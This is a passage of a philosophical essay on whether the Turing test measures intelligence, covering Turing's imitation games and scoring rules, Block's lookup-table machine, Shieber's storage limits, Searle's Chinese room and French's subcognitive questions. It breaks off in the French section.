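# Does the Turing Test Measure Intelligence, and Do Abstract Concepts Need Sensorimotor Grounding?

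## What did Turing propose, and what would it mean for his test to measure intelligence?

The Turing test is a way of judging whether a machine is intelligent. A person converses with the machine in writing, and the machine does well if the person thinks it is human. The British mathematician Alan Turing, who had developed much of the theory behind the digital computer, proposed the test in 1950 and called it the imitation game. Philosophers have disputed its worth ever since, and researchers now run it on large language models.

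A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Its developers train it mainly to predict text. Given the words "The capital of France is", it rates "Paris" a likely continuation, and it writes a reply by making such predictions repeatedly. Developers usually train it further on human feedback, and often on images too. ChatGPT runs on LLMs.

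Two criticisms of the test concern its reliance on words. The milder one is that conversation shows only how well a machine handles language, and there is more to intelligence than language. The stronger one is that a system that has only words lacks something intelligence needs, because children get their concepts, including abstract ones, by looking, grasping and moving about.

That argument depends on a few terms. A concept is the mental capacity to group things of the same kind and reason about them. Someone with the concept of a dog can group a terrier with a Great Dane and infer that the next dog will probably bark. An abstract concept is a concept of something nobody can see or touch, such as justice. A rigged trial and an unequal division of a birthday cake look nothing alike, yet the same person may object to both as unfair. Grounding is the connection between a symbol and what it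 is about that makes the symbol meaningful to its user. The word "lemon" is grounded for anyone who can connect it with the fruit. Sensorimotor grounding is grounding that comes from the user's own perception and bodily action, such as squeezing and tasting lemons. The dispute is over whether any other kind of grounding is enough, and how perception and action could help anyone understand "justice".

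### The game and its three versions

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a game played entirely by people. An interrogator (C) sits in a separate room from a man (A) and a woman (B), knows them only as X and Y, and must decide which is the man and which is the woman. C questions them, ideally by teleprinter so that their voices don't help C identify them. A tries to make C choose wrongly. If C asks about the length of his hair, he may reply that it is shingled, with the longest strands about nine inches long. B tries to help C, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. She can add that she is the woman and that C should not listen to the other player, but this doesn't help because A can say the same thing.

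Turing then put a machine in A's place. In the form that has become standard, the other hidden player is a human, and C has to say which of the two is the machine. Turing called the hidden players "witnesses", and C may question them on almost anything. His sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge (the witness declines, saying it never could write poetry), a chess problem, and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621, but the correct answer is 105721. Turing didn't mention the error there, but later in the paper he explained that a machine built for the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would reveal it as a machine.

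Turing had described a smaller version, using chess, two years earlier at the end of a report called "Intelligent Machinery". A rather poor player sits in one room and exchanges moves with an opponent in another. The opponent is either a second poor player or a person working a "paper machine", a set of written rules followed step by step with pencil and paper. Turing thought the first player might find it quite difficult to tell which opponent it was. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) treats this game as a source of the later versions and argues, contrary to the usual reading, that so narrow a task makes the human resemble the machine. In any imitation test, the less information the channel lets through, the less a machine has to do to look human.

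The last version comes from *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a BBC radio discussion among Turing, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and two others. A jury replaces the lone interrogator and questions one hidden player at a time. It judges quite a number of times, and sometimes the player really is a man. A machine passes if it fools a considerable proportion of the jury. The jurors can't compare the machine with a human beside it, which probably makes their job harder.

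Turing also wanted judges who were not experts on machines. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) attributes this to his dispute with critics who were confident that humans are plainly superior to machines. If they were right, an ordinary person should be able to spot the machine. The jury could ask anything. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* that in the broadcast Turing allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks", which would include posing as a foreigner with a shaky grasp of the local culture.

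### What counts as passing

The 1950 paper contains an odd scoring rule. Turing asked whether the interrogator will go wrong as often when a machine takes the man's place as when a man plays against a woman. The philosopher Jack Copeland, introducing the paper in *The Essential Turing* (2004), reads this literally. The experimenter runs a batch of man-woman games and a batch with the machine in the man's place, and counts how often interrogators get it wrong in each. The machine does well enough if its figure is at least as high as the men's. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) adopts the same protocol.

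Experimenters who run the game on language models have tended to use a simpler standard. They report a win rate, which is the share of three-party games in which the interrogator picks the machine as the human, and compare it with the 50% expected from random guessing.

The same machine can pass under one of these rules and fail under the other. Suppose that men posing as women fool the interrogator in 30% of games. A machine with a win rate of 35% then passes on Copeland's reading, although interrogators still identify it correctly about two times in three. If the men instead succeed in 55% of games, a machine with a win rate of 50% fails on Copeland's reading, although interrogators do no better than chance at telling it from a human. Turing's wording supports Copeland's reading, but the 50% mark has the advantage that a reader can interpret it without knowing how well a particular group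 of men can imitate women.

Susan Sterrett (2000), in *Turing's two tests for intelligence*, argues that Turing's paper, read literally, contains two tests that he wrongly presented as equivalent. In the familiar one, the machine tries to pass for human. In the other, a man and a machine each try to pass for a woman, and the experimenter compares their success. Both are then attempting something that doesn't come naturally to them. Sterrett prefers this second test because it uses a human's performance to set the standard without requiring the machine to behave like that human. She thinks this makes it immune to many of the usual objections.

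This may have merit as a proposal for a better test, but it is doubtful as an account of what Turing meant. Copeland points out that later in the 1950 paper Turing gives the part of B to a man, that in 1951 he wrote of a machine imitating a brain, and that in 1952 he said the machine has to pretend to be a man.

Turing wrote that he believed that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. People often read this forecast as a pass mark, so that a machine passes if it fools 30% of judges for five minutes. The forecast appears in section 6 of the paper, where Turing turns to his own beliefs, well after he sets out the comparison with the man-woman game in section 1. He does not write that a machine at that level thinks. The figure also matches neither scoring rule. Fooling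 30% of interrogators falls well short of chance, and it would equal the men's performance only if men also fooled 30%, a number Turing never supplied.

His later remarks also suggest that 30% was not the pass mark. Proudfoot notes that in 1952 he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. If 30% had been the pass mark, he would have been predicting in 1950 that a machine would pass by about 2000. He could have changed his mind in those two years, or been imagining tougher questioning, so this is weaker evidence than the paper's wording.

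This effort over the rules may be misplaced. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) counts four different pairings of players in the 1950 text, and *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) concludes from such variety that the game was an illustration within a larger argument about what digital computers could do. Turing's own words give this reading considerable support. When he imagined a reader asking why nobody tried the experiment straight away, he replied that the question was about imaginable computers, not the ones then available. Yet he also wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment. He seems to have wanted someone to run it eventually and to have left the details to them. Anyone who runs it has to choose a pass mark and defend the choice.

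### Why Turing left out the body, and what he thought about the senses

Typing hides the players' voices and also helps the game draw what Turing called "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man", which he considered an advantage. He saw little point in making a thinking machine more human by dressing it up in artificial flesh. He did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, any more than a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Witnesses may brag about their strength or charms, but the interrogator cannot demand a demonstration. In 1952 he made the same point about the brain, saying that its cold-porridge consistency is of no interest when we ask whether something thinks.

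Turing saw the wall between judge and player as an advantage, but Efimov, Dubrovsky and Matveev criticize it in *What's Stopping Us Achieving Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023). They argue that it removes the partner's physical embodiment and reduces the partner's responses to a limited set of verbal ones. They also blame it for decades of research confined to language.

But Turing's reasons for leaving out the body apply only to the examination, not to how the machine learns beforehand. A machine with cameras and hands could still take the test by teleprinter. His remarks suggest different answers to whether a machine could come to understand language without senses.

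In the 1948 report, Turing considered building a whole artificial human but rejected the idea as too slow and impractical. He then listed things that a machine with little or no body might try: games such as chess, the learning of languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. He wrote that learning languages would be the most impressive of these because it is the most human. But he doubted that it was feasible, because it seemed to depend too much on sense organs and locomotion. Turing's modern critics hold a similar position.

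By 1950 Turing was less worried about this. He suggested that instead of programming an adult mind, engineers should build a "child machine", a simple program with plenty of blank space, and educate it. It could not be taught exactly as a child is, because it would have no legs and might have no eyes. Turing thought this need not cause too much concern. He said the example of Helen Keller, the American author who lost her sight and hearing at nineteen months, showed that education can take place as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means.

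Keller is an awkward example because she could still touch, smell, taste and move, and she could see and hear for her first nineteen months. Her case supports the claim that a learner can do without sight and hearing, but Turing offered no argument that a machine could learn with no senses at all.

He similarly hedged his estimate of the memory required. He guessed that the brain uses most of its storage to retain visual impressions and only a small fraction for the higher kinds of thinking. He also guessed that a billion binary digits (about 125 megabytes) would be enough to play the game satisfactorily, "at any rate against a blind man". He evidently suspected that a sighted opponent might be harder to match.

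At the end of the paper, Turing wrote that one could start machines on a very abstract activity such as chess, or give a machine the best sense organs that money can buy and teach it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which approach was right and thought people should try both.

### Four things that "it measures intelligence" can mean

People who defend or attack the test are often talking about different claims. One is that passing is sufficient for intelligence, so anything that passes is intelligent. Another is that passing is necessary, so anything intelligent would pass. A more modest claim is that passing is evidence, so a pass should raise one's confidence that the machine is intelligent. The word "measures" most naturally suggests a fourth claim, that scores on the test rise and fall with intelligence. Psychologists call this construct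 validity, the degree to which a test's scores track the quality its users want to measure.

Turing himself conceded that a machine need not pass the test to be intelligent. A man pretending to be a computer would fail at once because he is slow and inaccurate at arithmetic, but this would not show that he cannot think. Likewise, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is so unlike human thinking that any interrogator would notice. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" and answered only that it need not trouble anybody if a machine does play well. Failing the test therefore does little to show that a machine cannot think. This also means Turing was not defining intelligence as success in the game, since a definition would make passing necessary as well as sufficient. In 1952 he said that he did not want to give a definition of thinking.

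Most of the philosophical dispute has been over whether passing the test is sufficient for intelligence. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science attributes the claim that it is to Turing, and Copeland calls the claim arguable, noting that breathing spontaneously is likewise sufficient, though not necessary, for being alive. He also distinguishes a stronger version of the claim, which covers every conceivable machine, from a weaker one, which covers only machines that could exist in the actual world. An imagined device that converses by retrieving replies from a store too large for anyone to build would refute the stronger version but not the weaker one. Copeland thinks Turing needed only the weaker version. Turing may not have been fully committed even to that, since in the broadcast he suggested calling machines that pass "Grade A" to avoid begging the question of whether they think.

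The claim that passing is evidence of intelligence is weaker than the claim that passing is sufficient for it. Passing is evidence whenever an intelligent machine is more likely to pass than an unintelligent one, and the strength of that evidence depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. In an invented example, an observer gives a machine a 10% chance of being intelligent before the test. If intelligent machines pass 80% of the time and unintelligent ones 10%, a pass raises that chance to about 47%. If engineers find tricks that let unintelligent machines pass 60% of the time, a pass raises it only to about 13%. Passing would be sufficient for intelligence only if unintelligent machines never passed.

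*A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* discusses the philosopher James Moor, who rejected the idea that Turing was offering a definition and treated the game as a source of inductive evidence. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Stuart Shieber (2008) observes that philosophers mostly regard the test as hopelessly flawed as a sufficient condition for intelligence, yet refusing to call a machine intelligent after it passed a full version would look like orneriness. Moor's reading also eases this tension, because evidence can be strong enough to make refusal unreasonable without being a guarantee.

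Construct validity is a separate issue. Passing a test could be good evidence of intelligence even if scores on it made a poor scale. A machine that wins 60% of its games may be no more intelligent than one that wins 40%, only better at seeming human. In Turing's addition example, a machine would lose by instantly giving the correct answer, 105721, and do better by waiting half a minute and answering 105621, though this shows less arithmetical ability. Choosing a believable mistake takes some skill, and Turing expected a faulty machine to give itself away by making the wrong sort of mistake. But the skill is in knowing how people add, and a machine far better than people at everything could still win only by hiding its superiority. Turing offered the game as a criterion for thinking, and he never proposed in the 1950 paper that the win rate was a scale of intelligence.

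## Could a machine pass the test without being intelligent?

Turing encountered an early version of this question in the work of the British neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. In a 1949 lecture, Jefferson said he would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet or a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it had felt, and knew that it had done so. He called merely signalling such feelings "an easy contrivance".

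Turing (1950) took this as a denial that his test was valid. He replied that, on the most extreme form of Jefferson's view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be that machine. By the same standard, nobody can be sure that anyone else thinks. Turing wrote that people adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks" rather than argue about this forever. They can judge each other only by words and actions, and a machine that converses equally well seems to deserve the same courtesy.

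Turing also doubted that the contrivance would be easy. He imagined questioning the sonnet-writing machine as an examiner questions a student, to test whether it understood its poem or had learnt it parrot-fashion. The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the machine objects that nobody would like the comparison. When the interrogator points out that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind, the machine answers that people mean a typical winter's day, not a special one. Turing didn't know what Jefferson would make of a machine that could keep this up, but he did not think Jefferson would call it an easy contrivance.

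This reply works well against anyone who demands certainty about other minds, but less well against someone who only wants strong evidence, because behaviour is not our only evidence that other people have minds. Each of us knows that our own brain produces thoughts, and other people have similar brains. The American philosopher John Searle similarly argues in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that we credit apes and dogs with mental states partly because we can't otherwise make sense of what they do, and partly because they have eyes, noses and skin like ours. A digital computer can produce the same behaviour but lacks this physical resemblance, so the same conversation is somewhat weaker evidence of a mind in a computer than in a person.

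The computer scientist Stuart Shieber compares the two sides' views of intelligence to having a cold and being fluent in Italian. People who reject the test think intelligence is like a cold. A child can fake one by coughing, because being ill means having the germ. People who accept the test think intelligence is more like fluency. Nobody can fake that through an hour of perfect Italian conversation, because fluency consists of talking like that. To show that intelligence is like a cold, a critic needs a case of something that behaves exactly as an intelligent being would but isn't intelligent.

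### Block's lookup-table machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block set out to describe a machine that could pass the test without being intelligent. He first improved the definition of intelligence he meant to attack by removing the judge, since some judges are gullible and others might reject an intelligent machine for its machine-like style. The improved definition says that conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He used the word "capacity" because a paralysed person, or a clever person acting stupid, still has this capacity without using it. He also granted that someone could define "sensible" without mentioning intelligence, though he doubted it.

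He then described a machine that meets this definition.

1. Programmers list every string of sentences that a person could type in an hour. English has a finite number of words, so the list is finite, though enormous.
2. They keep the strings that read as conversations in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, they imagine a particular person giving them. Block suggests his Aunt Bertha.
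3. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored strings that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B.
4. The interrogator types another sentence, C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one, and types its fourth sentence. It carries on like this for the rest of the hour.

The machine replies sensibly to whatever the interrogator types, yet Block thought that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it on the machine's list of replies.

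Block compares the machine to a man called Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones lets the first grandmaster open and copies that move against the second. He then copies the second grandmaster's reply against the first. The grandmasters are in effect playing each other, and anyone who finds this out will stop thinking of Jones as a genius.

Block argues that a machine equipped to learn and solve problems would have its own intelligence, much as children do even though their parents helped produce it. The lookup-table machine, by contrast, never works anything out. This distinction is his answer to the objection that his reasoning would rule out intelligence in any machine, since every program owes its abilities to its programmers.

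Block concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour, a view he called psychologism. He allowed that a machine could be intelligent without thinking as we do. If Martians arrived, traded with us and wrote for our journals, he thought it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds worked differently. His argument excludes at least one way of producing conversation and leaves many others open. He admitted that he couldn't say exactly what the machine lacks, beyond a certain "richness" of information processing. He didn't need to, because someone can reject a definition of life that counts paper clips as alive without having a better one.

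*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's fault lies in its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal process. If that is right, Block hasn't found two systems that behave alike but differ in intelligence. However, he stipulated that the machine would reply sensibly to anything an interrogator said within the hour, so it is hard to see what mistake the interrogator could catch in that time.

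### How big would the table be?

A conversation of 1,500 characters runs to about 300 words. English text is quite predictable. A "u" nearly always follows a "q", and "much" usually follows "Thank you very". A common estimate is that English carries about one bit of information per character, so each extra character only doubles the number of plausible texts. That gives 2^1500 conversations, or roughly 10^451, far fewer than the 27^1500 there would be if every character could equally well be any letter or a space. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so even if every atom could store a whole conversation, the table would need about 10^371 universes.

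Shieber reversed this calculation to find how long a conversation must be before no possible table could cover it. He assumed the universe could store one bit in every region about 10^-35 metres across, a scale below which physicists think storage is impossible. This comes to about 10^184 bits, which he rounded up to 10^200. A table that size could cover only about 670 characters of conversation, or less than a minute of talk. If he had underestimated the universe's storage by a thousand orders of magnitude, the table would still cover only about 4,000 characters, or four minutes.

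In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber also allowed for the time signals take to cross the machine, because a table the size of the universe could take billions of years to reply. This lowers the limit to about 27 seconds of conversation. For a machine with a one-mile radius that stores a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, the limit is about 5.6 seconds.

The same arithmetic shows that language models are not lookup-table machines. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers, at 16 bits each, holds about 2^44 bits, enough to cover every conversation of about 44 characters, or roughly eight words. Such a model may repeat passages from its training text, but it can't have a stored reply for everything that people might type.

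The argument so far has a gap, because an interrogator tries only a few conversations, and a fairly small table could cover them. Shieber fills this gap with the interactive proof, an idea from computer science in which someone demonstrates an ability by meeting a series of random challenges. He compares it to throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. If 75 out of 100 darts land on red, the red area could in principle be less than half of the board, but that result would then take remarkable luck.

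Suppose a machine replies sensibly in at least 75 of 100 randomly chosen conversations. If it could handle no more than half of all possible conversations, the chance of this result would be at most about 1 in 500. With 1,000 conversations and the same success rate, the chance would be around 1 in 10^27. A machine that can handle half of all conversations of any reasonable length isn't using a table, because half of 10^451 is still far too many to store.

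Shieber's argument is weakest where it assumes that the questions are random. People tend to open conversations in similar ways, and a designer who can guess what they will type needs a much smaller table. Block himself suggested a machine that combines relatively few stored conversations with tricks for dodging everything else. He thought it might do as well as most people, who get bored, misread questions and ramble. Shieber's argument is therefore much stronger when the interrogator is inventive than when the questions are predictable. The interrogator also has better evidence than anyone who reads the transcript afterwards, because only the interrogator knows that nobody arranged the questions in advance. Shieber says that researchers in his field have learnt to be wary of published transcripts for this reason.

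Block had expected objections about size. He estimated that an hour's conversation would require around 10^1500 strings, but said this didn't matter because his opponents were offering an account of what intelligence is, and a counterexample to that kind of account only has to be logically possible. Block thought no experiment could show that intelligence is the capacity to converse, just as no experiment could show that bachelors are unmarried.

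Shieber agrees that the lookup-table machine is conceivable and that passing the test therefore doesn't logically guarantee intelligence, but he denies that this has much bearing on machines anyone could build. A defender of the test can require that a machine converse sensibly without needing storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block says that this concedes his point, because it puts a condition on what happens inside the machine. Shieber replies that a conversation of a minute or so is enough to check whether the machine meets the condition. I find no real conflict between these positions. Block is right about the definition, and Shieber is right that a pass by any machine of feasible size is strong evidence that it isn't just reciting. As Shieber points out, this defeats only one argument against the test, and another might still succeed.

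### Searle's Chinese room

Searle's argument is the best-known argument that a machine could pass the test without being intelligent. It applies to every possible program, so calculations about storage can't refute it. Searle was arguing against what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things. He had in mind programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Such a program would answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story never says so.

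Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first by shape alone. Then he gets a third batch, with more rules that tell him which shapes to send back. Without his knowing, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, and they call what he sends back answers. In time the rules become so good, and he follows them so quickly, that his answers are as good as a native speaker's.

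He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese, yet he has everything a computer would get from the program. Searle concludes that running a program can never by itself be enough for understanding. A program has syntax (rules for handling symbols by their shape) but no semantics (the symbols aren't about anything).

The conclusion needs two premises: that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, and that if he doesn't, nothing else there does. Hardly anyone rejects the first. Defenders of the systems reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley, reject the second. They argue that the man is only one part of a larger system that includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese.

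Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, without the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. If critics say that his head contains two subsystems, one for each language, Searle replies that they are nothing alike, because the English one includes the knowledge that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one has only rules about which squiggle follows another.

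I don't think the memorising answer works. Something can contain a whole system without sharing its properties. A laptop can run a program that imitates an old games console, and the imitation console can freeze while the laptop keeps running. Likewise, the man could fail to understand Chinese while a process he carries out does understand it. Imagining a man with a few slips of paper is also an unreliable way to judge such a process. If the program took a trillion arithmetical steps to produce each word, as a large language model may, the man would need more than 30,000 years per word at one step a second.

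But this only shows that the system might understand, and gives no positive reason to think that it does. Searle complains that his critics' only reason is that the room gives good answers, when the dispute is about whether good answers are enough. He adds that one could also describe the stomach as processing information, though nobody thinks it understands anything.

Defenders of the robot reply, which came from Yale, grant that shuffling symbols isn't enough. They propose putting the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols have some connection with the things they stand for. Searle welcomes the concession but rejects the proposal. He imagines himself inside the robot, where some of the symbols he receives come from the camera and some that he sends out move the legs, but none of them mean anything to him. His answer assumes that the connection with the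 world counts only if the man inside is aware of it. Defenders of the reply can deny that and say that the robot has to be connected, not the man. Philosophers and cognitive scientists later took up this dispute as the symbol grounding problem.

A third group suggested that the program might simulate every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaces the cells with water pipes and has the man open and close valves according to a rule book. The system gives the right answers, but he says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of the brain's activity but not its causal powers, the physical properties by which a brain produces understanding. This is the least satisfying part of his case because he never says what those properties are. He thinks that machines can think, since brains are machines. He allows that Martians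 made of different stuff might think too, and he treats the question of which materials would work as an empirical one. His critics deny that anything is missing once the pattern is complete.

Some people replied to Searle, as Turing had to Jefferson, that we know other people understand Chinese only from their behaviour. Searle answers that he is asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. That seems fair, but it leaves largely open how good the evidence from behaviour is. He concedes that if a robot behaved just like a person, and we knew nothing else about it, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit it with a mind. He would withdraw that judgement only on learning that a formal program explained everything the robot did.

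### Readings that don't define intelligence by the test

James Moor's view that a pass is evidence of intelligence is compatible with what Searle concedes, because later discoveries can outweigh that evidence. Douglas Stalker objected in 1978 that a pass is better explained by the machine following a computational procedure. Moor replied that intelligence explains it at least as well. I think both explanations can be true, just as a chess program can both follow a procedure and play good chess. They would compete only if following a procedure ruled out thinking, and to assume that is to assume Searle's conclusion.

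The more serious difficulty for Moor is that designers can build a machine specifically to pass the test. *The flawed Turing test*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a machine built to track rats across a city. If that machine also passed the Turing test, the result would be astonishing and very good evidence of intelligence. A pass by a machine built for the test is much less impressive, just as an exam result is less informative when the student has practised only the exam. Language models fall somewhere between the two, because developers mostly build them for other uses but train them to continue human writing, which is close to what the test rewards.

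Daniel Dennett was less worried about tricks. Shieber quotes him as saying in 1985 that the test, as Turing conceived it, is "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking". The interrogator may ask about anything and follow up on any answer, as in Turing's conversation about the sonnet, so a machine that relies on tricks should soon fail. Dennett was impatient with philosophers' imaginary counterexamples, and he thought Turing had been trying to put a stop to such arguments. But his confidence depends on how hard the interrogator probes. He later distinguished "friendly conversation" from "aggressive probing", and he was defending only the test that uses aggressive probing.

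Moor and Dennett both assume that there is a fact about whether the machine is intelligent, which the interrogator tries to discover. Diane Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications*, argues that Turing didn't think of intelligence this way. In his 1948 report he called it an "emotional concept", and wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. Two people might disagree about the same machine because one had worked out the rules behind its behaviour. On Proudfoot's reading, intelligence is response-dependent: a machine thinks if we react to it in the game as a thinking thing, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on the test puts her view. Many philosophers think of colour in a similar way, holding that for a tomato to be red is for it to look red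 to normal people in normal light.

This reading explains why Turing wanted a human interrogator, and it fits what he wrote in 1948. But an objection Searle raised against a different target also applies to it as an account of intelligence. He wrote that if having a mind were only a matter of how observers respond, people could treat hurricanes as having minds if they liked. A defender can answer that only some responses count, just as only how a thing looks in normal light counts for its colour. The defender must then say which interrogators count and how long they must talk to the machine. It is hard to see how to decide this without already having a view about what intelligence involves. Unless the account covers only machines that could really exist, the lookup-table machine is also a difficulty, because the interrogator would respond to it just as to Aunt Bertha.

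William Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, uses some of these ideas to sort current views on language models into three groups. Some people say the models have passed the Turing test and that this is a sign of intelligence. Others agree that the models have passed but deny that they are intelligent, as someone persuaded by the Chinese room would. A third group denies that they have passed. Rapaport thinks people talk past one another because there is no single Turing test and because they have different judges in mind. He thinks the models pass with a "credulous" judge, who has an ordinary conversation and can't tell the model from a person or doesn't care to, but fail with an "incredulous" judge, an expert who looks for particular features of intelligence and finds some of them missing.

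He lists eighteen such features, including making plans, acting without a prompt, remembering earlier conversations, revising beliefs and caring about truth. He grants that the list may become outdated quickly, and parts of it already have. Agents built on language models now plan and carry out software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Two parts of his position are also in tension. He insists that a judge should go by output alone, and that if a machine met every criterion by mere "donkey work", donkey work would be enough. This flatly rejects Block's conclusion. But some of his criteria concern what is inside the machine. He grants that models seem to draw inferences and revise their beliefs, then marks them down because they have no separate module for doing so. The missing modules shouldn't count against them if only output matters. But if the modules do matter, Block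 was right, and a conversation can settle only indirectly whether a machine is intelligent.

Rapaport concludes that current models aren't intelligent, but that this matters less than whether people think they are. That may be true of the social risks that concern him, such as people trusting answers they ought to check. But it doesn't help anyone who wants to know what passing the test shows about the machine.

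### Which of the four claims survives?

Turing gave up the claim that passing is necessary for intelligence. The claim that passing is sufficient fails if it covers every conceivable machine, because Block's machine is conceivable and isn't intelligent. If the claim covers only machines that someone could build, Block's argument doesn't refute it, but it remains unproved. It would be false if Searle were right about programs, or if some shallow method other than memorising could fool a determined interrogator. Nobody has ruled out such a method.

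Block's and Searle's objections are much weaker against the claim that passing is evidence of intelligence. Block's machine doesn't refute this claim, since evidence doesn't have to rule out every conceivable alternative, and Searle accepts it for anyone who hasn't looked inside the machine. The strength of the evidence depends on the test. Passing a long examination by an inventive interrogator would be very strong evidence if nobody had tuned the machine for the game. Passing as human in five minutes of small talk would be weak evidence if the machine was built to seem human, because a machine with little intelligence might well manage it.

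None of these arguments supports the claim that test scores rise and fall with intelligence. Block notes that "intelligent" in this debate means having thought or reason at all, not being more intelligent than someone else.

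## Does a test by conversation reach anything beyond language?

In daily life, people judge intelligence by more than talk. They notice whether someone spots a car pulling out, packs a suitcase well or gets better at a card game over an evening. Perception, skilled action, planning and learning all seem to be part of intelligence. An interrogator in the imitation game can directly observe only what the witness types, so critics say the test samples verbal output and misses the rest.

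A test conducted in words can measure abilities other than language. Passing a written chemistry exam, for example, shows that a student knows some chemistry as well as how to write. Turing relied on this when he wrote that question and answer suits "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". In his sample chess problem, the interrogator has only a king, the witness has a king and a rook, and it is the witness's move. The witness replies "R-R8 mate". This reply requires almost no grammar, but to find the move the witness must work out where the pieces stand and which squares they attack.

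Turing's imagined oral examination on the sonnet also tests much more than wording. The witness needs a sense of metre, some idea of what people find flattering, and enough knowledge of Dickens to discuss Mr Pickwick. But Turing wrote both sides of the conversation, so it is not evidence that a machine could give such answers.

An interrogator can test planning and some kinds of learning in the same way. They can ask for a plan to cook dinner for six, then announce that the oven has broken, or they can invent a card game, explain the rules and play a few hands by text. A short conversation won't reveal whether the witness can learn a trade over several years, but only because it doesn't last long enough.

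The critics have a stronger case with perception and skilled action. A witness may explain how to ride a bicycle without being able to ride one, and most cyclists can't explain how they keep their balance. An interrogator can ask what a friend's face looks like but can't check whether the witness would recognise it. Turing accepted this limit, since his rules forbid practical demonstrations.

Turing suspected that a missing bodily ability could have wider effects. He thought it would be idiotic to build a machine that enjoys strawberries and cream, but he added that being unable to enjoy them makes other things harder, such as friendship between a person and a machine. The psychologist Robert French later argued that an interrogator could detect such missing abilities through text alone.

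### French's seagulls

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, French (1990) agreed with Turing that any machine that passed the test would be intelligent, but argued that the test is far too hard and too specific to humans to be useful.

He imagines a Nordic island where seagulls are the only flying animals anyone knows. Two philosophers there try to define flight. They reject moving through the air because a thrown pebble does that, staying aloft because clouds do, and having wings and feathers because penguins have them. They adopt a test instead. They track a real seagull on one radar screen and a machine on another, run any experiment they like, and certify that the machine flies only if they can never tell which is which.

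This test correctly excludes bullets and soap bubbles, but it also excludes helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds, and perhaps even seagulls from other islands. It is a test for flying like a Nordic seagull. French thinks the Turing test is likewise a test for thinking like a human, particularly one from the interrogator's culture.

Turing had already conceded that failing the test proves little, so the parable doesn't contradict him, but it does show how much intelligence the test could miss. French also complains that the test doesn't allow for degrees of intelligence. He ranks spiders below sparrows, sparrows below dogs, dogs below monkeys and monkeys below eight-year-old children, and he thinks a good test should roughly reflect such differences.

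How well the parable fits depends on the interrogator. French's philosophers can watch for as long as they like and try anything, while Turing's forecast was about an average interrogator with five minutes. That interrogator is more like an islander who glances at the sky and could easily mistake a drone for a gull.

### Questions that draw on a lifetime in a body

French also explained how a demanding interrogator would catch the machine: by asking what he called "subcognitive" questions. Their answers reveal part of the vast network of mostly unconscious associations that people build up over their lives.

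One method uses reaction times. People recognise "butter" as a word faster just after seeing "bread" than just after seeing "dog". The day before the test, the interrogator times a sample of people on many such pairs. She then gives both witnesses the same task and picks the one whose times are closer to the sample's average as the human.

A critic might call this unfair, because reaction times seem to have little to do with intelligence. French therefore offered questions that look perfectly ordinary, and he added more, about smells and bodily sensations, in a later article, *Peeking behind the screen* (2000). They include:

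- How good a name is "Flugly" for a child's teddy bear? How good is it for a glamorous film star?
- How good a name is "Flugblogs" for a breakfast cereal?
- How would you rate dry leaves as hiding places, or pens as weapons?
- Does freshly baked bread smell nicer than a newly mown lawn?
- Is a mouthful of Coca-Cola more like a slap on the backside or a foot waking up after going to sleep?

French thinks the made-up word "Flugly" suits a teddy bear because it calls to mind "cuddly", "snugly" and the Ugly Duckling. Programmers can't store answers to questions about such words in advance, since an interrogator can always make up another one. Asking about dry leaves as a hiding place poses a similar problem, because their definition doesn't mention hiding, but many people remember crawling under a pile of them as children.

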